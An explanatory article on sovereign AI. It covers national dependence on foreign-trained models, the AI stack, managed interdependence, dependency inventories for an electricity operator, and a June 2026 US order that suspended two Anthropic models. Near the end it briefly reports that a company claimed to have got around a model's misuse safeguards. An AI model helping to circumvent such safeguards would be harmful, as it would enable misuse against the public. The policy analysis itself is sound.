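# Sovereign AI and national dependence on foreign-trained models

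## What it means for a country to depend on foreign-trained AI

Sovereign AI is a state's ability to run, change and govern the AI it relies on without another state's permission. It comes in degrees, and a state may have a lot of control over its data but almost none over its chips. The idea became central to technology policy in the 2020s because companies in two producer states, the United States and China, make nearly all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), while public services, infrastructure and industry elsewhere increasingly run on them. A country that gets its frontier AI from the producer states is a dependent state. Some dependent states, such as the United Kingdom, India and Japan, are also middle powers, with significant economic or diplomatic influence of their own. A model is foreign-trained if an organisation under another state's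 law trained it, wherever it now runs.

### Training, weights and access

A national electricity operator might use a foreign model for two jobs. When a line trips, engineers would give it sensor logs and maintenance records, and it would list likely faults. Programmers would also use it to maintain the software that balances supply and demand. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report of the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, lists power grids among the functions for which few countries would happily rely on an adversary's technology.

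The supplier made the model by training it. Training starts with a vast set of random numbers. The developer repeatedly runs text and code through them and adjusts them until the model predicts the text well. The finished numbers are called weights. South Korea's A.X K1, a government-backed model, illustrates the scale of training. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained it from scratch, meaning it started from random numbers rather than another developer's finished model. A.X K1 has 519 billion weights, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The main training run took about 73 days and used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips.

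Inference, which means running a trained model to get answers, needs far less hardware at any one time than training. At one byte per weight, A.X K1 takes up about half a terabyte, so four H200 chips have just enough memory to hold it, though serving many users at once takes more. The difference in timing matters as much to a dependent state as the difference in hardware, because training is finished abroad before the electricity operator signs a contract, while inference continues every day and whoever controls it can stop it at any time.

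Under API (application programming interface) access, the weights stay on machines the supplier controls. The operator sends its logs over the network and receives a diagnosis. The supplier sets the price, retires old versions when it likes, and can refuse further requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so the operator can download the model and run it on its own machines, and nobody abroad can take that copy back. The operator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as thirty years of the operator's own fault records.

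In a common arrangement between these, a foreign company runs its model in a data centre inside the dependent country. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, warn against relying too much on location, because a rule that data must stay in the country does not stop a foreign firm from managing the data, or the firm's home government from making demands of it. They also point out that a country can lose control it had at first, since each update or link to an outside service may bring back a foreign dependence.

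| How the operator gets its model | Who holds the weights | Who runs the machines | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Foreign supplier | Foreign supplier | Every answer |
| Foreign supplier's data centre on home soil | Foreign supplier | Foreign supplier | Operation, updates, chips |
| Open-weight foreign model on the operator's machines | The operator, and anyone else who wants them | The operator | New versions, chips |
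| Model trained from scratch at home | Domestic developer | The operator or a domestic company | Usually the chips |

### The layers beneath the model

Every row has an entry in the last column because a model is only one layer of the AI stack. The others are energy, chips, data centres and cloud services, data, applications and skilled people. The electricity operator supplies its own energy and owns its fault records. The application is the control-room program that shows the diagnosis, which a local firm may well have written. The skilled people are any engineers the operator has kept who could swap one model for another.

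Chips are the hardest layer of the AI stack to produce domestically. In *Sovereign AI in 2025*, Dale (2025) puts Nvidia's share of the world market for AI processors at around 80 per cent. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. For the most advanced chips, TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Even the United States therefore lacks a complete domestic stack, but it has enough influence over the Dutch and Taiwanese parts of the supply chain that Dale considers it sovereign in practice.

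This is why CNAS describes a national data centre as shifting a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. But the two exposures take effect at different speeds. The operator loses its diagnoses the same day if the supplier ends API access. If a producer state stops chip exports, the operator's existing chips keep working, and it is affected only when they need replacing or can no longer meet demand.

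As of late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail them by some months. CNAS estimated that 90 per cent of the compute (computing power) needed to develop and deploy frontier AI is located in the United States and China, based on a June 2025 survey of chip clusters. Five companies control 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to the UK government's April 2026 statement *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. A country can therefore host more compute without gaining control over it.

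### Where "sovereign AI" came from

Arguments about sovereignty over technology are older than the current models. China set out a policy of "cyber sovereignty" in a 2010 white paper, and the European Union later made "digital sovereignty" a theme of its rules on data and online services. In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, Hogarth applied this concern to machine learning. He predicted that governments would protect national AI companies and block their sale, and he asked whether Britain should have let Google buy the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Dale traces the rise of the phrase "sovereign AI" to European policy discussions around 2020. In *A New National Purpose* (February 2023), Tony Blair and William Hague, British politicians from opposing parties, urged the government to develop "sovereign general-purpose AI systems" with domestic firms and to found a public laboratory modelled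 on OpenAI and DeepMind.

Nvidia then made the phrase famous. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris audience in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). He made similar remarks in Dubai the following February. Later that month, Nvidia published Lee's *What Is Sovereign AI?*, which defines the term as a nation's capability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. In remarks quoted in VentureBeat's *Why countries are in a race to build AI factories*, Huang said countries must not export their knowledge and culture and have someone "resell AI back to them".

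Nvidia sells the chips that a sovereign AI programme needs. DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024) noted that by May 2024 the company was describing sovereign AI as a "multibillion dollar" line of business, and Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports that it now brings in roughly $30 billion, or 14 per cent of revenue. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of Nvidia's definition, which counts a country as sovereign if it produces AI at home, without mentioning where the chips come from. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the concern itself, which Hogarth, Blair and Hague had all voiced before Huang's speech in Paris.

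The term "sovereign AI" now covers policies that have little in common. Huynh (2026) writes in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* that for the European Union it has meant keeping foreign cloud companies away from sensitive work, while for Malaysia it has meant hosting both Amazon's and Alibaba's data centres so that it always has an alternative. According to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told governments in Delhi in February 2026 that they could have sovereign AI immediately by adopting the American stack.

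Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) attributes the ambiguity of "AI sovereignty" partly to vocabulary that was left unsettled in the internet era and whose vagueness was politically useful. Companies also use the word, usually to mean control over their own software. Governments variously use it to mean security, growth, regulatory reach or models that speak the national language well. The meaning also varies by layer of the technology. "Compute sovereignty" might refer to the country where a data centre stands, the nationality of its owner or the nationality of its chip supplier. An Amazon data centre in Malaysia full of Nvidia chips would give Malaysia compute sovereignty only in the first sense. Defining sovereignty in terms of permission avoids some of this ambiguity, because it is possible to establish who outside the country could stop a system from running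 or stop the country from changing it.

### The argument for building at home

The case for a national frontier model has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI is becoming an input to nearly everything a country does, including its power supply, its science and its defence.
2. Only a few states have companies that can make frontier AI.
3. The maker, or the government whose law binds the maker, can cut a user off, watch what the user does, steer the model's answers or overcharge for them.
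4. A country without frontier AI falls behind the countries that have it, in wealth and in arms.
5. Therefore a state must build a frontier system of its own.

In 2023, Blair and Hague wrote that general-purpose AI would soon be foundational to society and the economy. They argued that depending entirely on outside providers would therefore put national security and competitiveness at risk, and that Britain might have only months to act.

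The electricity operator illustrates the third premise. It could lose its fault diagnosis overnight if the model became unavailable, as Anthropic's models did when they were withdrawn in June 2026. An intelligence service could learn where the grid is weak from the logs that pass through a foreign company's machines. If someone had tampered with the model during training, it might leave a flaw in a software patch. The supplier might also double the price once the engineers who could manage without the model had retired.

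Hogarth gave the fullest early statement of the fourth premise. He saw three ways a lead in AI might become a lead in power: new businesses that displace old ones, new weapons and cyber capabilities, and faster research across science, which he thought might matter most. He presented economic or military supremacy as the extreme case, not a forecast. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) states a milder version, that Britain "risks falling behind" American and Chinese advances.

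This argument combines two complaints. One is that the country is dependent, meaning someone else has power over it, and the other is that it has fallen behind other countries. A state can have either problem without the other. Suppose a grid operator uses the best American model through an API and repairs faults faster than any other operator in the world. Its country hasn't fallen behind, but a decision in Washington could still force its engineers back to paper manuals. Now suppose an operator in a neighbouring country runs a three-year-old model on its own machines, with its own staff. No foreigner can switch the model off, but each year the operator's blackouts last longer relative to those in other countries. The remedies also differ and can conflict. More foreign AI would help the neighbour but leave the first operator more exposed. A domestically run system of modest quality would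 protect the first operator but wouldn't help the neighbour.

The two complaints meet in one scenario, which Hogarth takes from the investor Kai-Fu Lee. If AI profits pile up in American and Chinese companies that other countries cannot tax, those countries may lack the money to support workers whom AI displaces. They may then have to accept subsidies from whichever state supplies their software, and their relative poverty would give that state a hold over them.

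The fourth premise is also ambiguous, because "without frontier AI" can mean without using it or without making it. It is easier to believe that countries which cannot use the best models will fall behind, but that claim supports buying models at least as well as building them. The conclusion requires the stronger claim that countries which use frontier AI without making it will also fall behind. Otherwise, the argument must rest on dependence alone.

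### Managed interdependence

The main rival view accepts much of the argument but not its conclusion. If complete independence is out of reach, a country should choose which dependences to accept and arrange the rest so that no one supplier or state has too much power over it. Tanner and colleagues call this managed interdependence. They judge control of the full stack infeasible for almost any country, and recommend that governments map their dependences layer by layer, act where they can, spread their purchases across several suppliers and partners, and require technical standards that let them switch. The electricity operator might buy the best foreign model for software maintenance, where a week's interruption is a nuisance, but run an open-weight model on its own machines for fault diagnosis, where even an hour's interruption matters. It might still import its chips.

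The idea comes from the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argued in 1977 that modern states are tied together in too many ways for any to stand alone. Stanford HAI calls it "strategic interdependence" and gives perhaps the clearest test of success, which is whether a state can still rearrange its dependences when it wants to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "partial sovereignty". The Tony Blair Institute now argues, in *AI isolationism would be a mistake*, that no country can be fully sovereign and that each should sort its needs under "Control, Steer, Depend". This is less of a reversal than it looks, since the 2023 report objected to being *entirely* dependent.

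Singh and Sengupta have put the choice into a small mathematical model. A planner divides a budget among data, compute, models and local norms. Each yields capacity with diminishing returns, and control over models also gets a bonus proportional to data capacity multiplied by compute capacity, so that neglecting either one shrinks it. A weighted sum of the four capacities gives a sovereignty score, S. Separately the planner picks a degree of openness to the outside world, O, between 0 (autarky) and 1. The aim is to maximise

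W = αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

where α is the weight on sovereignty, g and k set the benefits of openness, p is the exposure that each unit of openness brings and λ is how much the country minds exposure. Money should go wherever the next unit buys the most sovereignty. Openness should rise until its extra benefit equals its extra risk, which works out at

O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

whenever that falls between 0 and 1. A country that minds exposure more, or faces a less trustworthy supplier, should open up less. If λp is at least as large as (1 − α)gk, the best choice is no openness at all, so the mathematics does not by itself rule out isolation; the answer depends on numbers that somebody has to estimate. The model also leaves out something important. Openness has no effect on the sovereignty score, as though imported technology could not add to domestic capacity. Yet the 38,000 processors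 in the Indian government's compute programme all came from American firms, by the count of Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*.

Joshi cites a deal between India and the United Arab Emirates as an example of managed interdependence. Under it, the Emirati company G42 is to set up a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and American chips, and Indian rules will govern the data. She writes that the Emirates themselves first tried to use both American and Chinese technology. After Washington tightened export controls on them in 2023 (rules that require a government licence before a technology goes to foreigners), they cut back on Chinese suppliers and relied more on the United States. They have since bargained for good terms, but the choice of partner was only partly theirs.

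The usual objection to this approach is that a state may believe it is managing its dependence when the supplier still has more bargaining power. Stanford HAI concedes that the softer kind of sovereignty can create a false sense of security. There are commercial interests on this side of the debate too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft donate to both of the institutes behind the report by Tanner and colleagues, which states that no donation influenced its findings.

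A country that pursues managed interdependence can still build AI of its own. In her April 2026 speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall, as UK technology secretary, promised both more support for British AI companies and closer work with other middle powers. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) goes further and proposes that Britain and its European and Commonwealth partners jointly pay for open-source AI that none of them could afford alone.

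## Finding where a country depends on foreign models

A government has to find its dependencies before it can manage them, and few governments know in detail what software they run. Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that neither the French state nor French companies had a complete map of their dependencies. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026) also records his complaint that buyers learn far less about where a program's parts came from than they can about a sausage, which they can trace back to the pig. Foreign models are especially easy to miss, because a supplier can put one inside a product that nobody bought as AI.

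### Taking the inventory

The best starting point is a list of functions, meaning work whose loss somebody would notice, such as diagnosing grid faults or paying pensions. A list of AI contracts would be quicker to compile, but it would miss models built into other products. Some industrial devices now come with AI that may need an internet connection to work, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies published in December 2025. The agencies advise infrastructure operators to list their AI components and everything that relies on them. They also suggest asking each supplier where it hosts its models and whether the product works without a connection to the supplier's cloud.

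The next step is to trace each function down the AI stack, from the application to the model, the data centre and the chips, including every subcontractor along the way. The European Commission did something similar when it bought cloud services for EU institutions. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* has 43 questions, 19 of which bidders had to answer separately for every technical layer. In April 2026 the tender led to a €180 million contract with four providers, according to the Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). The Commission relied on bidders' own declarations, and it admits that checking them took a lot of work.

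For each layer, the inventory should record who can stop it, who can see into it, who can change it, and how long it would take to replace. Strubel argued for examining the levers that foreign states hold without presuming that they mean harm, because a technology choice can bind a country for 20 or 30 years and its alliances may not last that long.

Each question needs its own answer, since a measure that addresses one may do nothing about the others. Confidential computing, for example, lets a customer run a model on sensitive data without the cloud company being able to read the data. CNAS (2026) reported that at least two American cloud companies offered it in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa by April 2026. But the company can still switch off the machines. Strubel likewise said that encryption gives no protection against a "kill switch", an order from abroad that ends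 a service remotely.

Replacement time is the hardest answer to get right. An estimate from someone who has never tried the switch is little more than a guess, and it becomes less reliable as staff who remember the old methods leave. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can cause staff to lose the manual skills they would need in an outage.

The last step is to rank the functions by how much harm an outage would cause. Spending is a poor guide, because an expensive coding assistant may matter less than a cheap forecasting tool. Banks in the European Union already rank their outside IT services in a similar way, in a register required by the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). For each function, the European Banking Authority (EBA) lists fields that include how critical it is, how soon the bank must restore it and what would happen if it stopped. Projective Group's *The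 DORA Register of Information* adds questions about suppliers, such as how easily the bank could replace the supplier, whether it has an exit plan and whether it could bring the service in-house.

To combine the layers into one verdict, the Commission gives each service the lowest level it reaches on any objective. This makes sense because someone abroad who can switch off one layer can stop the whole service. But if a buyer applies the rule strictly, almost everything fails. The Commission found its top level, full sovereignty, of little use for now because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. It helps to apply the rule over a fixed period, because API access can end in a day while a halt to chip exports may take years to matter.

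### The electricity operator's inventory

Suppose the electricity operator buys its forecast of the next day's demand from a domestic software company. The purchasing office records a domestic supplier and sees no foreign dependence. But the company's program sends weather bulletins and notices of large public events to an American model through an API, and uses the reply to adjust the forecast. Tracing this function down the stack gives the following table, in which the times are hypothetical.

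| Layer | Who can stop it | Who can see into it | Who can change it | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application: the forecasting program | Domestic software company | Domestic software company | Domestic software company | One year |
| Model: American, used through an API | Its developer or the US government, the same day | Its developer | Its developer | Three months |
| Data centre and its energy: in the United States | Its owner or the US government, the same day | Its owner, unless it uses confidential computing | Its owner | Three months, together with the model |
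| Chips: Nvidia's, in that data centre | Nobody quickly, since they are already installed | The data centre's owner | Nvidia, through software updates | Many years |
| Data: records of past demand | The operator | The operator, the software company and, for whatever the program sends, the model's developer | The operator | Irreplaceable without a copy |
| Skilled people: two engineers at the software company | The engineers, by resigning | Not applicable | Not applicable | Six months |

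The operator then repeats this for its other functions and ranks them.

| Rank | Function | How the foreign model gets in | How long the grid can cope without it | Time to replace | Harm if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fault diagnosis | The operator calls an American model through an API | One hour | Three months | Longer blackouts |
| 2 | Next-day demand forecast | A domestic supplier's program calls an American model | One day | Three months | More power stations on standby and some risk of shortages in cold weather |
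| 3 | Early warning of substation faults | A foreign manufacturer builds a small model into its controllers | One month | Several years | Avoidable damage to equipment |
| 4 | Maintaining the balancing software | Programmers call an American model through an API | A few weeks | One week | Slower updates |

The operator has a problem wherever replacing an AI system would take longer than the grid can cope without it. Software maintenance may be the company's largest AI bill, but programmers can switch to another model before anyone outside the company notices. For diagnosis, replacement would take nearly three months longer than the grid can cope. The gap for the forecast is almost as long, and the operator would have learned of it only when the service failed.

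The substation controllers differ because the model runs inside the device. Nobody abroad can stop it by closing an account, but the manufacturer can alter it with an update. CISA and its partners expect to find small predictive models like this one close to the equipment and large language models mostly in the business offices. They say that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. If the inventory includes a language model that controls a circuit breaker, the operator should remove it, whatever country it came from.

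A single operator's table doesn't show how many other organisations rely on the same supplier. If the grid, the hospitals and the banks all use one American model, an interruption that each could survive alone would affect them all at once, so a government office has to merge the operators' tables. Strubel gave an example from before the 2024 Paris Olympics, when a faulty update to the leading security product disabled millions of computers worldwide. He thought France suffered less partly because fewer of its organisations used that product. The merged table also needs protection, because an attacker could use it to choose targets.

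### Which dependences a state wants to reduce

Ranking by outage harm suits a government that mainly fears a cut-off, but governments pursue sovereign AI for other reasons too. CSET's two-part framework includes these reasons. The first part groups a state's motives into national interest (security and prosperity), technological sovereignty (control of sensitive data and critical infrastructure), and soft power (culture, values and influence over standards). The second part sorts the technical layers into those the state builds and those it gets from abroad.

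CSET applies this to five countries. It identifies the main motive as national interest for the United States and China, technological sovereignty for France, soft power for Singapore, and all three for India. Singapore has built open-source language models for Southeast Asian languages, but it uses American and Chinese cloud companies and imports its advanced AI chips. Its exposure is high when measured by the harm an outage would cause, but this is much less of a failure if the aim was a model that handles the region's languages well.

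A government's motives therefore help it decide which column of the inventory to act on. A government that fears a cut-off should focus on who can stop each layer, while one that fears espionage should focus on who can see into it. A government worried about language and culture needs to be able to change the model, and may not mind whose chips the model runs on. CSET also adds talent, capital, research, governance and security to the list of things to trace, alongside hardware and software.

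The framework's weak point is its evidence for the motives. CSET drew on national documents and leaders' statements, which show how a government presents its policy. A government may talk about culture while worrying mostly about jobs. The framework also doesn't help much with a country like India, where all three motives apply and someone still has to choose between them.

### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

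Nobody outside a government can compile a full inventory, so comparisons between countries have to use public records. The most complete comparison is probably CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which includes projects that meet three criteria. First, a government must have backed the project with both a formal instrument, such as a law or contract, and a real contribution, such as money or computing time. Second, the project must have an explicit national purpose. Third, it must put public resources into AI infrastructure, a model or a dataset. If the budget is disclosed, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. The index excludes the United States and China.

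The index also leaves out contracts that are mainly for ready-made AI, including API access. It therefore shows what governments are doing about dependence but doesn't measure well how dependent they are. A country could run its whole civil service on an American model and have no entry. The electricity operator's API contract for fault diagnosis and the foreign model behind its demand forecast wouldn't appear either.

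In August 2026 the index listed 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Infrastructure made up 59 per cent of the projects, models 32 per cent and data 9 per cent. Two-fifths of the countries had only one project, and only a handful, including India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, had programmes running in all three categories.

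More than three-fifths of the projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and roughly half disclose an American one. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. Among model projects that name the model they adapted, most started from an American one.

These shares are best read as minimums. Between April and August 2026, the proportion of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent. Governments may be finding more suppliers at home, or they may only be publishing less. For example, every partner in the CNAS entry for South Korea's A.X K1 is Korean, so the project's use of Nvidia chips isn't recorded as a foreign partnership. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term. The spending totals also need caution, because they combine money that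 governments have spent with money they have only announced.

### Products sold as sovereign

Many companies now offer to remove these dependences for a fee. Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed the offers of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and smaller firms, and concluded that these more often rearrange dependence than end it. Their institute, Stanford HAI, has received money from four of the five large companies, and Landay, one of the colleagues, consults for Google. These ties may be a reason to look harder at their advice that buyers will have to accept some dependence on American suppliers, though not to doubt their criticism of the products, which is unflattering to the donors.

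The most limited sovereign cloud product is local hosting with extra controls. The American company still owns and runs the data centre, but it keeps the data in the country and may let customers hold their own encryption keys, as Microsoft does. This removes much of the supplier's ability to see the data, but the supplier can still stop the service, and both it and its customers remain exposed to American law. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that they could receive one.

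In a stronger arrangement, a local company runs the cloud on foreign technology. S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence firm Thales, operates a cloud service using technology, software and AI components from Google, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. SecNumCloud is France's strictest certificate for cloud security, with 1,200 points to check. Strubel told the inquiry that this model gives a solid guarantee against foreign access to data and against a kill switch ordered by a foreign government.

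Local operation still leaves a country dependent on updates. The European Commission says that a service at the lowest level it accepted in its own tender would keep running if the foreign technology company cut off access, but would get no more updates or security patches. Strubel said that if Europe as a whole lost its updates, the situation would quickly become untenable. Local operation therefore replaces a sudden stop with a slow decline, which is worth having, though how long the decline takes depends on how soon attackers find a flaw that nobody can patch.

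Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between these two. Staff who live in the EU run it, and it is physically separate from the rest of Amazon's network, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it protects less against American law than the partnerships with local firms do.

Disconnected installations give the customer the most independence from the supplier. The supplier's equipment is in the customer's building, run by local staff with security clearance, and has no link to the supplier's cloud or, in some cases, to the internet. Nobody can switch it off with a command from abroad, but the customer still needs the supplier for new hardware and for updates, which have to be carried in by hand. Governments use these systems mainly for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, and keep many of them secret, so there is little public evidence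 of how well they work when a supplier withdraws. Meinhardt and colleagues question whether every system sold as disconnected really is.

All three cloud arrangements cover only the machines and the people who run them, so the buyer still has to ask which models the supplier will install and on what terms. Under its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI adapts its models to a country's language and needs, and in about half of its 18 partnerships it has also planned data centres. The partner gets local hosting and a more suitable model, but it can't inspect or modify the underlying model. It also depends on OpenAI's plans, as Britain found when the company shelved its data centre project there.

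Nvidia sells complete data centres called "AI factories", which are often run by the national telephone company. By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found them in 25 countries. A buyer doesn't need the big American cloud companies and can run any model it has the weights for. But switching to another maker's chips later would mean rewriting a lot of software, and the buyer needs American permission to buy more Nvidia chips. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of US export controls on these chips.

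Buying from a different country changes which country has power over the buyer. The Chinese firm Zhipu AI markets "sovereign" packages of Chinese models on local hardware to foreign governments, and CSET notes that the buyers remain dependent on Chinese technology. The smaller companies that Meinhardt and colleagues looked at, including India's Sarvam and Britain's Nscale, all depended on foreign chips, cloud partners or models.

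*Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) proposes questions that can help a buyer see past most of the marketing for products sold as sovereign AI. Does the product increase the country's ability to make independent choices? Does it reduce lock-in? Does it keep systems open without creating new weaknesses? An Nvidia data centre does fairly well on choice of model but badly on lock-in. A disconnected installation does well on continuity, but the buyer is still locked in if it cannot move its work to another supplier's equipment.

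### Common errors

The most common mistake, which Singh and Sengupta warn about, is to assume that a country controls its AI because its data is stored locally. A program that uses locally stored data can still send questions to a model abroad. By 2024, governments in sub-Saharan Africa had adopted 71 rules on keeping data in the country, compared with 66 in Europe and Central Asia, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That does not mean African governments have more control over their AI.

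Counting data centres misleads in a similar way. Europe and Central Asia had 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in 2025, up from 3 in 2018 and more than North America's 41. This count leaves out privately owned clusters, which are most of the world's large ones. Stanford HAI warns that its figures are only a proxy for high-end computing capacity. They also don't cover who supplies the chips, who may use the machines or whether anyone is using them to run a public service.

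Updates and licences are easier to overlook because they cause no trouble until something goes wrong. An inventory that records only where a system runs does not distinguish a model under an open licence, which the country may keep and modify, from one it may use only until a contract expires. For every program in the stack, the operator should record who issues the updates, when the licence ends, whether the software must check the licence over the network, and whether the operator may legally repair the program if the supplier stops doing so.

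## Judging how likely a cut-off is and what it would cost

An inventory shows who could cut off a foreign model. To decide how much protection to buy, the electricity operator also has to estimate how likely a cut-off is, how long it would last and what each day would cost. The best evidence is a single case from June 2026, when a US government order cut off customers worldwide from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

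### How access ends

A country can lose access to a foreign model because of a government order, sanctions, or the supplier's terms, prices or insolvency. A government order caused the June 2026 cut-off, which lasted 18 days.

Sanctions are government orders too, but they target particular people or organisations. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49 per cent owned by Russia's Rosneft, a few days after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. Neither India nor the United States had imposed these sanctions. A government that considers only whether the United States might cut it off will miss part of the risk, because an American supplier may also obey other states where it does business.

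A second sanctions case began in February 2025, when the Trump administration sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended services to the court, though it acknowledged a process that ended with Khan's disconnection. The dispute is over who disconnected him and how much choice they had. Both sanctions cases involved the kind of online service through which most customers reach AI models, though neither involved a model itself.

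Suppliers also set their own limits. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't sell to, such as China, wherever those companies operate. A supplier can also delay a new model. OpenAI did this in September 2026 after its researchers raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Existing users keep the models they have, but a delay can disrupt plans that depend on the new one.

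The clearest cases of price rises and insolvency come from ordinary software and hosting. After Broadcom bought VMware, whose software many companies use to run their data centres, AT&T complained in a 2024 court case that Broadcom wanted to raise AT&T's price by 1,050 per cent. When the British IT company 2e2 collapsed in 2013, its administrators asked customers for nearly £1 million to keep the data centres running while the customers retrieved their data. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) consider the frontier developers commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. They expect another company would probably buy a failing developer, though it might then charge more or improve the models more slowly.

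Customers usually get some warning of a price rise or a supplier's business failing, which may be enough if the inventory shows a short replacement time. Government orders and sanctions can take effect the same day. Woodward and Rogoyski add that customers usually have no contractual remedy, since the supplier is obeying the law and can't fix the problem itself.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponised interdependence" for the way a state can turn a commercial network into a source of power. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off from the network, which they called the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through it, which they called the panopticon effect. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments,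 has been used in both ways. The US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

A frontier model behind an API fits this description fairly well. Every question from the electricity operator passes through machines that a few companies control, and one government has authority over most of those companies. The June 2026 order to suspend access was an example of the chokepoint effect. There are also signs of how the panopticon effect could work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. After the order, Anthropic promised to tell US officials quickly about significant patterns of misuse. Companies have good security reasons for both practices, and neither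 shows that officials read foreign customers' questions. But keeping the data for 30 days creates records that a government could demand.

The comparison with SWIFT is imperfect because a bank can't easily leave a network that other banks use, whereas an electricity operator can change AI models on its own. Using access to AI for coercion is therefore more likely to drive customers away for good, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect repeated coercion to speed this up. But switching between American suppliers gives customers little protection, because the same government has authority over both.

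### From chips to weights

The United States applied export controls first to AI hardware and later to AI models. From October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it later extended the restrictions to countries that might pass the chips on. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It was the first US rule to restrict exports of advanced models' weights.

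The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to chips, countries under US arms embargoes got almost no access, and all other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import. The middle tier included some American allies, such as Poland, and several of them objected.

The rule covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers don't publish them) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An Nvidia H200 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would take more than nine months to reach the threshold. By the same arithmetic, South Korea's A.X K1 used about a twenty-fifth of the threshold amount. A fixed threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to train better models with less computing.

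The diffusion rule would have affected an American company that wanted to install its best model in a data centre in the operator's country, because that means sending the weights abroad. It would not have stopped the operator from using the same model through an API. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. The laws behind it stayed in force, and 13 months later the Commerce Department used them to restrict API access.

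### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its selected partners and Fable 5 to the public. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse.

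At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

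#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

In the Axios article *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an administration official gave the government's reasons. Another company said it had found a way around the model's safeguards, and officials feared what a hostile user could do with it. The government had also unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to delay the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. This last reason doesn't depend on any fault in the safeguards, and it could apply to any model that finds flaws faster than agencies can fix them.

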